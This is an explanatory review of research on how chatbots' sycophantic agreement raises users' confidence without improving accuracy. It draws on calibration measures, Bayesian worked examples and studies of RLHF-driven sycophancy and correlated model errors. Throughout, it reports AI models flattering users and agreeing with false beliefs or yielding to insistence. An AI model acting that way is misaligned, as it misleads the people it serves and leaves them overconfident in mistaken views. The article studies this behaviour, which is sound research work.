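# How AI agreement raises people's confidence whether or not they are right

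## Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often agree with their users. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how this affects people's judgment, and they often find that people come away more confident in what they already thought, even when they were wrong.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with a chatbot's help. Suppose a player guesses that the numbers go up by two. The chatbot replies with 8-10-12, which seems to confirm the guess and makes the player more confident. But the guess is wrong, because the rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. Among players who used a default chatbot, with no added instruction to agree or disagree, confidence rose by an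 average of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale over three rounds, and only 5.9% ended with the correct rule.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or favour the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only agreement in cases that call for correction, qualification or resistance. Sycophancy also extends beyond factual claims. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for approval of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. In one of their examples, a user says they think they did something wrong and the model replies that their actions made sense, which contradicts the user's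 statement but still tells them what they wanted to hear.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users comes partly from training on human approval. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that light training of this kind increases agreement with false beliefs if, among the answers the chatbot would already give, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user.

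There is evidence that people prefer AI responses that agree with them, although not strongly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. In a well-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI began to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o three days after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

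More recent work suggests that preference training mostly adds to sycophancy that models already have. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and curated example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different sycophantic behaviours appear at different stages. Models trained only to predict text already shift towards a claim in the prompt, but dropping a correct answer because the user objects appears mainly after later training. These were all small open models,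 and commercial chatbots may become sycophantic in a different way.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Psychologists use the word metacognition for a person's monitoring of their own knowledge, understanding and performance. Confidence is one product of that monitoring: how likely a person thinks it is that a particular answer or belief is correct. Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that are correct. Overconfidence is the difference between the two, when that difference is positive:

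overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Zero average overconfidence does not guarantee good calibration, because a person can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors can cancel out. Researchers therefore often group answers by confidence level and compare confidence with accuracy within each group, as *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains.

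Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. One measure of it is the probability that the person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 100% means they had more confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 50% is no better than chance. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that people often confuse discrimination with calibration. Someone who gives 60% confidence to every answer and gets six in ten right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help identify which four are wrong.

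The table below uses invented numbers to show how agreement can affect these measures. A person answers ten questions and tells a chatbot each answer. The chatbot agrees every time, and the person changes none of the answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | Yes | 85% | 96% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | Yes | 75% | 92% |
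| 5 | Yes | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | No | 65% | 86% |
| 7 | Yes | 60% | 82% |
| 8 | Yes | 55% | 78% |
| 9 | No | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | No | 30% | 64% |
| Average confidence | | 65% | 85% |
| Accuracy | | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Overconfidence | | 5 points | 25 points |
| Discrimination | | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy stays at six out of ten while average confidence climbs by 20 points, so overconfidence grows from 5 points to 25. Discrimination is unchanged, because the right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both before and after. The person still ranks their answers equally well but no longer knows at what point to start doubting them. If they looked up every answer they were less than 70% sure of, they would catch three of their four mistakes (answers 6, 9 and 10) before the conversation, but only one afterwards.

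Agreement could also damage discrimination without changing the averages. Suppose the person had ended with 64% confidence in answer 1, which is right, and 98% in answer 10, which is wrong. Average confidence would still be 85% and overconfidence still 25 points, but discrimination would drop to 9 pairs in 24, or about 38%. Readers cannot distinguish these two outcomes if an experiment reports only average confidence. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will appear to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. This makes discrimination hard to compare across groups when help from an AI also changes how many answers people get right.

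A rise in confidence is not a problem in itself. If the chatbot had corrected two of the wrong answers, accuracy would be eight out of ten, and average confidence of 85% would leave overconfidence at the original 5 points. Reassurance can also improve calibration when accuracy stays the same. If a person gets six in ten right but is only 40% sure on average, a rise of 20 points would make their confidence match their accuracy. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out the general rule that, when people make decisions together with an AI, a change in confidence without a change in accuracy always alters calibration. Whether calibration improves or worsens depends on where the person started.

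Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, cannot be calculated for opinions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. For these, researchers can measure attitude certainty, which is how sure a person says they are of such an opinion. There may be good reasons to worry when attitude certainty rises, but the rise cannot be called overconfidence in this sense.

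### Four things people can be confident about

Studies that report an effect on "confidence" have often measured different things. Some measured how sure people were of their own claims. Players in the number game rated how likely their rule was to be correct, and Cheng and colleagues asked people how far they were in the right in a personal dispute. Others measured how well people thought they had performed. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people used ChatGPT to work through 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI, and overestimated their own scores by about four points.

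A person can also be confident in their understanding of how something works or why an answer is correct. If they think they understand it better than a test shows, they have an illusion of understanding. Finally, a person can be confident in the AI's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's explanations and asked them for the probability that the model was correct.

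These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone believes that a contract clause is valid, a chatbot says that it is not, and they accept the correction. They are now more confident in the AI's answer and less confident in their original claim. They may also expect a better score on a quiz about contracts, and may still be unable to explain what is wrong with the clause. When the AI agrees with someone, its answer and their claim are the same statement, so confidence in one is confidence in the other. Studies of trust in AI answers do not necessarily show the effect of agreement, however. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose multiple-choice questions that most participants could not answer without help, so their experiments are informative about how people judge a model's text, but much less so about what happens to a belief that someone already holds.

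Each kind of confidence is also checked against a different standard. An answer key settles whether a claim is correct. An estimate of performance is compared with the person's actual score, which in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment reflected work done with ChatGPT's help, not what the person could do alone. Checking understanding takes a separate test, usually without the AI, because a student can be rightly certain that a chatbot's answer is correct and still fail the next problem of the same kind. Even within a single task, people do not simply add up their confidence in each answer to estimate their score. Someone might be 80% sure of each of 20 answers, which implies 16 correct, but guess at the end that they got 13. Fernandes and colleagues therefore collected both a rating after every problem and an overall estimate.

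Different kinds of confidence can influence one another, but researchers have to show this case by case. Li and colleagues found that the confidence an AI states in its predictions can influence people's confidence in their own. Their 270 participants made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and 40 more alone. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's level during the joint stage and stayed closer to it afterwards. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct weakened the effect.

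### Inflated compared with what?

Whether a chatbot appears to inflate confidence can depend on what it is compared with, as the number game shows. Batista and Griffiths gave other groups of players chatbots with specific instructions about which sequences to present, and measured how much the players' confidence changed from the first round to the third.

| Chatbot | Change in confidence | Players who found the rule |
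|---|---|---|
| Default | +5.4 points | 5.9% |
| Sequences that fit the player's guess | +9.5 points | 8.4% |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | −20.6 points | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | −56.8 points | 29.5% |

The default chatbot raised its users' confidence by about 5 points from where they started, which is a small effect. Their confidence came out 26 points above that of the contradicting chatbot's users and 62 points above that of players who saw random sequences. It was 4 points below that of players whose chatbot confirmed every guess, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. About 70% of the players who saw random sequences still had the wrong rule at the end (right-hand column), so much of their loss of confidence was justified. Results for that group call for some caution because 16% of its members never gave a final rating, compared with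 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

A contradicting chatbot is a particularly difficult baseline for measuring how much agreement raises confidence, because contradiction lowers it. Of the 26-point gap in the number game, less than 6 points came from people becoming surer. In live conversations about personal disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Without ratings from before the conversation or from people who talked to no chatbot, it is also impossible to tell how much of that difference came from the sycophantic chatbot raising people's ratings and how much from the other chatbot prompting second thoughts.

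Comparing people with their earlier selves avoids this problem but creates another, because people may become more confident just by spending time on a question. Measuring the chatbot's effect requires a comparison group that does the same task without AI. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues took this group from earlier research by other psychologists. In their second study, with 452 people, they recruited their own. This makes the comparison more reliable because participants come from the same pool and work under the same conditions.

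Whether an agreeable AI appears to raise confidence can depend on the comparison and the measure, even within one experiment. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: a default version, two told to be agreeable to different degrees, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. By confidence they mean attitude certainty, since the questions had no right answers. Across all versions, certainty rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale from before to after the conversation, and the average change did not differ significantly between versions. But certainty fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and only 3.6% with the default one. That difference was statistically significant, although the test across all four versions fell just short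 of significance after correction for multiple testing. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the overall rise came from talking to a chatbot.

The default chatbot is also a poor substitute for a neutral one. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark tests, the default version agreed with users' stated views well over half the time. An experiment that finds no difference between an agreeable chatbot and the default may therefore have compared two sycophantic chatbots.

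## When agreement counts as evidence and when it is an echo

How much a chatbot's agreement should raise someone's confidence depends on how likely the chatbot was to agree if they were wrong. Suppose a doctor reads a scan without knowing a colleague's diagnosis and reaches the same one. The colleague can reasonably feel surer, because the doctor would probably have reached a different diagnosis if the first one were wrong. This is independent corroboration, meaning agreement from a source whose answer did not depend on the other person's. An echo is agreement produced by the user's own statement. The chatbot would have agreed whether the statement was true or false, so its agreement is not new evidence.

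### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this difference. It is easiest to use with odds. A 60% chance of being right is the same as odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

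Suppose a user answers questions with two options and gets 60% right. An adviser who gets 80% right answers the same questions without seeing the user's answers, and the two make their mistakes independently. When the user is right, the adviser agrees 80% of the time. When the user is wrong, the adviser agrees only by making the same mistake, which happens 20% of the time. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds that the user is right from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 86%.

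Counting cases gives the same answer. The user and the AI are both right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so they agree on 56%. When they agree, the user is right 0.48/0.56 ≈ 86% of the time.

Disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and lowers the user's confidence in their own answer to about 27%. Averaged over all the questions, their confidence is still 60%, the same as their accuracy. An independent adviser therefore gives this user no reason to be more confident overall. It does improve discrimination, because the user becomes surer of answers that are more likely to be right and less sure of the others.

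Now suppose the adviser always agrees. Agreement is then equally likely whether the user is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the justified confidence stays at 60%. A user who mistakes this agreement for independent corroboration will be 86% confident but right 60% of the time, which is 26 points of overconfidence.

Real chatbots are somewhere in between. For example, an adviser might echo the user half the time, whether or not the user is right, and judge independently the rest of the time. It would agree with a right answer 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time and with a wrong one 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so agreement justifies about 69% confidence. The table shows how this changes with the amount of echoing.

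| How often the adviser echoes | How often it agrees | Justified confidence after agreement | Justified confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| A quarter of the time | 67% | 76% | 27% |
| Half the time | 78% | 69% | 27% |
| Three quarters of the time | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Always | 100% | 60% | (never disagrees) |

The last column does not change because an echo never produces disagreement, so this kind of adviser disagrees only when it has judged independently. Echoing half the time halves the rate of disagreement for both right and wrong answers, which leaves the likelihood ratio at 1 to 4. Agreement from this adviser multiplies the user's odds of being right by only 1.5, while disagreement divides them by 4. People who ignore all of a chatbot's opinions of their ideas because they know it is sycophantic therefore miss its disagreements, which are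 the most useful of those opinions.

The same reasoning applies when a chatbot objects and then gives way because the user insists. If it would have given way whether or not the user was right, its retreat has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the objection still counts as evidence. All this assumes that the chatbot is reasonably accurate when the user's opinion doesn't influence it, and that nothing else, such as an instruction to play devil's advocate, made it disagree.

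To choose the right row of the table, users would need to know how often their chatbot echoes them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models both a naive user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, and an informed one, who tries to estimate how sycophantic it is. One clue is how often the chatbot agrees. An adviser that agrees 89% of the time with someone who is right 60% of the time can't be judging independently. But people seldom know their own accuracy, and frequent agreement could also mean that they are usually right.

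Test results give a rough idea of how weak agreement can be as evidence. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who added statements such as "I believe the answer is X" to questions. Models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs 46.6% to 95.1% of the time, with an average of 63.7%. Even if a model with the average rate agreed with every correct belief, the likelihood ratio of its agreement would be 1/0.637, or about 1.6. That would raise a user's justified confidence from 60% to 70%. Agreement from a model with the highest rate would raise it to only 61%.

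Independent agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more possible wrong answers. If a question has four options and the adviser's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will match a person's wrong answer only about 7% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and agreement raises 60% confidence to about 95%. An echo still has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a person who mistakes it for independent agreement ends up about 35 points too confident.

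### How dependence gets in

The simplest way for users to make an answer depend on their own view is to state that view before asking. The wording of a question can have the same effect. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" A chatbot is likely to say yes whether the question says "longer" or "shorter". If it would say yes to both, its answer isn't evidence for either. A chatbot can also agree without saying so, by choosing examples that fit the user's guess, as in the number game.

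Users may hide their opinion and still supply all the facts. Suppose a tenant describes a dispute with a landlord, and the chatbot concludes that the tenant is right. The tenant has learned that the conclusion seems to follow from their account, but almost nothing about whether the landlord would tell it differently or whether it leaves out an important clause of the lease.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of dependence as overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Suppose a person and an AI have equally good evidence, and each alone would be 80% sure of the same answer. If none of their evidence overlaps, their 4-to-1 odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the person can be 94% confident. If half of it overlaps, the paper's formula gives about 86%. If all of it overlaps, the person should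 stay at 80%.

Evidence here includes background knowledge as well as the facts of a case. A chatbot's knowledge of tenancy law may add evidence even when every fact about the dispute comes from the tenant. But an AI and a user can share a popular misconception without either having influenced the other, because models learn from what people write. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it looks, even if the user asked a neutral question.

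*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that when a person and an AI have overlapping information, the AI adds less that is new, and a person who doesn't notice the overlap counts the shared part twice. Assuming independence does no harm if there is no overlap.

People who doubt an answer often ask again. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) treats repeated questions to one model, or the same question to several, as a kind of jury. By its formula, three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. If the three answers come from one model that would have repeated itself whether it was right or wrong, they are still right 70% of the time.

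Independent advisers should also disagree fairly often. Five advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only 17% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that even 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time would have at least two on each side about 61% of the time. Constant unanimity is therefore a reason to suspect that advisers share their mistakes, unless the questions are easy enough that one would expect them all to agree.

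Asking models from different companies helps less than it may seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random mistakes by two models on a four-option question would match about a third of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. On about 14% of the questions, a user who counted votes would have missed a correct answer that at least one model gave.

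Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. When errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces squared error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. At 0.2, the equivalent is 2.1. If someone asks three chatbots a neutral question and all three support their view, they have some independent corroboration, but much closer to what one adviser would provide than three.

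### When a model has good reason to defer

A chatbot can take the user's opinion into account without being sycophantic. If users are right 60% of the time, their opinions are evidence, and a careful adviser would use them. But using them creates a problem even when the adviser does everything correctly.

Suppose the adviser from the worked example judges a question, learns the user's answer, and then reports a probability that takes both into account. If its own judgment matches the user's answer, it multiplies its odds of 4 to 1 by the user's 1.5 to 1, gets 6 to 1, and correctly reports 86%. The user should adopt that figure. If they treat it as a separate judgment and combine it with their own, they multiply 6 by 1.5 and get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

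If the adviser's judgment goes against the user, it correctly reports a 27% chance that the user is right, but the user makes the same mistake and raises this to 36%. Whether the adviser agrees or disagrees, the user counts their own opinion twice and ends up too confident in their original answer.

An adviser's agreement that takes the user's opinion into account can be more misleading when the adviser knows little. Suppose a user is 60% confident in an answer, and the adviser's own evidence gives odds of 1.2 to 1 against it. Combining the two gives odds of 1.25 to 1 in the user's favour, or about 56%. If the adviser reports only which answer is more likely, it will agree with the user. The user may then become more than 60% confident, although the adviser's own evidence was a reason to become slightly less confident.

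In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) designed a test to separate reasonable deference from sycophancy. They asked models how likely it was that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that people in a particular country would find a behaviour acceptable. Each question came in three versions: one with no opinion, one in which a named third person believed the claim, and one in which the user believed it. A model that treats opinions purely as evidence should shift its estimate about as much for the third person's opinion as for the user's. Atwell and colleagues count any extra shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

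They found that all six models for which they report shifts before any retraining moved more when the user held a belief than when a third person did, but the difference varied widely. They measured the shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where a shift of 0.4 takes a probability from 50% to about 60%. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 when the user stated a belief and by 0.32 when a third person held it, so only 0.08 was specific to the user. Mistral 7B, a small open model, moved by 0.26 when the opinion was a third person's and by a further 0.35 when it was the user's.

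The dividing line is approximate. A user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does, which could justify some of the extra weight. But Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning a third person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, so the comparison could already contain some sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues also asked whether the shifts made the models less rational. They used each model's stated probabilities to calculate how far it should have moved in response to the evidence in the question. When a model had already overreacted to that evidence, a further shift towards the user generally increased its error. When it had underreacted, the shift usually reduced the error, but they regard this as a coincidence rather than better reasoning.

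Developers who want to reduce sycophancy in GPT-4o mini can focus on the 0.08, but the whole 0.40 matters for its users because all of that shift came from adding their opinion to the question. Their opinion is not new evidence to them, even if it was sensible for the model to consider it.

### Whether people notice

Psychologists and economists tested how people handle dependent sources long before chatbots became common. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt. Participants rated their confidence, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. On half the trials, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they came from the estimates in the pool closest to the participant's own, and the researchers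 explained this in a heading on the screen. Almost any reasonable estimate has close neighbours in a pool of 100, so this agreement was very weak evidence that the participant's estimate was right.

Participants became more confident only when they saw estimates chosen for being close to their own. According to extracts from the article in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, they bet on their final answers 58% of the time in that condition, compared with 42% after seeing random estimates. In an earlier conference abstract, Yaniv and colleagues reported that people were more accurate after seeing independent estimates but more confident in their less accurate answers, even though they knew how the estimates had been chosen.

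Yaniv and colleagues use the term spurious consensus for agreement that can arise when opinions are not sampled independently. They suggested that people respond to consensus among advisers and pay too little attention to how it came about. But in their experiment, the advisers who agreed with each other also agreed with the participant. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt separated these two kinds of agreement by adding a group of advisers who agreed with each other but were far from the participant's estimate. Confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's own view. This makes the research more relevant to chatbots, since someone talking to a single chatbot sees no consensus among advisers but often hears their own view repeated.

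People also make this kind of mistake when they have all the numbers they need to correct it. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) studied how people treat related pieces of information as if they were independent. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container, using noisy estimates from four computers. In one round, these were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw all four numbers. The other saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where the last three were averages of the 12 with each of the other estimates.

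Participants in the second group knew how the reports worked, so they could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic. The best estimate for both groups was the average of the originals, 7.75. Anyone who averaged the four numbers the second group saw would get about 9.9, because the 12 also made up half of each report. A chatbot that mixes the user's opinion into its answer creates the same problem, with the user's opinion in place of the 12.

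Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate numbers. Tripling the payment for accuracy made almost no difference, and people did not improve over ten rounds without feedback. Individuals varied widely, though, and some corrected the overlap almost completely.

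Most people seem able to do the arithmetic but do not think to do it. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that drawing participants' attention to the overlap and the original numbers had large effects. The experiment measured people's estimates but not their confidence in them. In Enke and Zimmermann's model, from a 2013 version of the paper, people who ignore overlap swing too far in both directions, so their errors average out, but they think their estimates are more precise than they are.

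Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people care if several sources all rely on the same one. They ran five experiments with 240 people each. In the main version, people read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four positive articles cited four different experts for some people and the same expert for others. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone rated their agreement with the positive claim from 0 to 100, which the researchers treated as confidence. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than the comparison group's.

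| What people read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with a question about sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, read by people who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

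In the first four rows, repeating one source worked nearly as well as citing four, and the differences between the two columns were not statistically significant. People could usually identify the sources they had read, so poor memory does not explain this. The result held even among people who said beforehand that separate sources were more believable. They made up half the participants in the fourth experiment, and the fourth row shows only their ratings.

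Some of this may be reasonable. If four journalists all quote one expert, that expert may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make this explanation less plausible, though students might also pick the most convincing source. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people ignored repetition entirely, especially in the fourth row, which had only about 40 people per group. In the third experiment, people did discount the repeated source somewhat once the researchers removed the most extreme ratings. The safer conclusion is that people discount repetition too little.

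Readers did much better with the bear sighting, giving repetition little weight when four articles relied on one student who said they had seen the bear. People may find it easier to see that repeating an eyewitness's account doesn't add another eyewitness than to apply the same reasoning to an economic forecast. Many questions people ask chatbots are more like the forecast, since no single observation would settle them.

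### Tests with AI as the source

Few experiments have tested whether people notice this dependence when the source is an AI. The closest is probably the number game, where players became more confident after seeing sequences that the chatbot had chosen to fit their guesses. But the experiment did not compare players who knew how the chatbot chose its sequences with players who did not. Sasahara and colleagues leave how people respond when AI advisers disagree to future experiments, but they cite research in which a single dissenting AI on a panel made people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement confused them.

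Kong and colleagues applied their model to existing data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about 29% of the weight that Bayes' rule would justify. The data contained relatively little overlap, so Kong and colleagues could not determine precisely whether people noticed it.

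Such heavy discounting would partly protect people from echoes. If the user in the worked example gave agreement 0.29 of its full weight in log-odds, their confidence would rise from 60% to about 69%. That is 17 points too low if the adviser is independent, about right if it echoes half the time, and 9 points too high if it always echoes. But the data show how people chose answers, and people may discount an AI less when it agrees with them than when it disagrees.

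A direct test would give everyone the same agreeing answer from an AI. Half the participants would learn that the AI had seen their answer first, and the other half that it had not. If people treat a chatbot like the advisers in the calorie experiment, both groups will become about equally confident. If they treat it like the articles about the bear, those who know it saw their answer will hardly become more confident.

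## How agreement moves confidence on questions with right answers

In many experiments on AI advice, a person answers a question and rates their confidence, sees the AI's answer, then answers and rates their confidence again. If the question has a right answer, researchers can compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy.

### Four possible cases

When the AI agrees with a person's first answer in a trial, the person almost always keeps it, so usually only their confidence changes. When the AI disagrees, the person may switch, which can raise accuracy if the first answer was wrong or lower it if the first answer was right.

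The table uses the earlier example of two-option questions, where the user is right 60% of the time and the adviser, when judging independently, is right 80% of the time. The last three columns show how often each case occurs if the adviser echoes the user never, half the time, or always.

| AI's response | User's first answer | What can change | Never echoes | Echoes half the time | Always echoes |
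|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Right | Confidence | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| Agrees | Wrong | Confidence | 8% | 24% | 40% |
| Disagrees | Right | Confidence, and accuracy can fall | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Disagrees | Wrong | Confidence, and accuracy can rise | 32% | 16% | 0% |

An adviser that echoes the user's answer half the time agrees with the user's mistakes three times as often as an independent one. It also objects to right answers less often, but this doesn't make up for the mistakes it fails to challenge. A user who always adopted the adviser's answer would be right 80% of the time if the adviser never echoed and 70% if it echoed half the time.

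Even an AI that does not echo its users will often agree with them. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, participants' first and final answers both matched the AI's in 69% of the decisions they made with its help. They switched to its answer in another 19%.

Confidence ratings are harder to interpret when people switch answers. If someone goes from 70% sure of one of two options to 70% sure of the other, their rating stays the same, but their confidence in their original answer has dropped from 70% to 30%. Averaging ratings over all the trials with disagreement can hide changes like this.

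### How far confidence moves

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) ran 648 trials with 81 people. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, with a short explanation, that either supported their choice or named a different diagnosis.

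| What happened | Trials | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed | 324 | +0.96 |
| AI disagreed and the person kept their diagnosis | 176 | −0.36 |
| AI disagreed and the person switched | 148 | +0.24 |

Participants changed their diagnosis in 4 of the 324 trials in which the AI agreed, so agreement could have changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet their confidence rose by almost one point. The AI agreed at random, so its agreement carried no information about whether the diagnosis was right. Participants did not know this, and becoming more confident was reasonable if they thought the AI was a competent adviser. Whether the voice sounded human or machine-like made no measurable difference.

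The researchers were not medical professionals and did not score the diagnoses for accuracy, so their results cannot show whether people were overconfident to begin with, or whether agreement raised confidence in wrong diagnoses as much as in right ones. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from the explanation or from considering the case a second time, since everyone heard the AI before rating their confidence again.

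Confidence fell by an average of only 0.09 points after disagreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see the contrast with the large rise after agreement as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. But an unbiased person could show a similar pattern. In the example with the independent adviser, a user who starts out 60% confident should be 86% confident after agreement. After disagreement, they should switch answers and be 73% confident in the new one, so their confidence rating rises in both cases.

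The people who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed provide better evidence of bias, because their confidence fell much less than confidence rose when the AI agreed. But the people whose confidence the AI lowered most had probably changed their diagnosis, and leaving them out would make the fall look smaller.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants almost never changed an answer when the AI agreed with it, and they tended to become more confident in it. When the AI disagreed, confidence fell less among people who switched answers than among those who did not. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kappes and colleagues (2020) in which people could change a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

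These effects do not seem specific to AI. According to the same review, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that advice increased people's certainty more when it matched their first judgment. Once people decided to use advice, they did so in much the same way whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from other people.

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality*, found that people who talked to other people before making a final decision alone became more confident but did not make better decisions. Heath and Gonzalez suggested that people become surer because they build a case for their choice during the conversation, not because they gather useful information. If so, explaining an idea to a chatbot could raise someone's confidence even if the chatbot did not agree with it.

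### When the person and the AI are both wrong

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where an AI's mistake supports a person's own. The term comes from a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI confirmed it, and these false confirmations made up two thirds of all errors in the study. When the AI disagrees, people have a chance to catch their mistake, so the mistakes that remain are often ones the AI also made.

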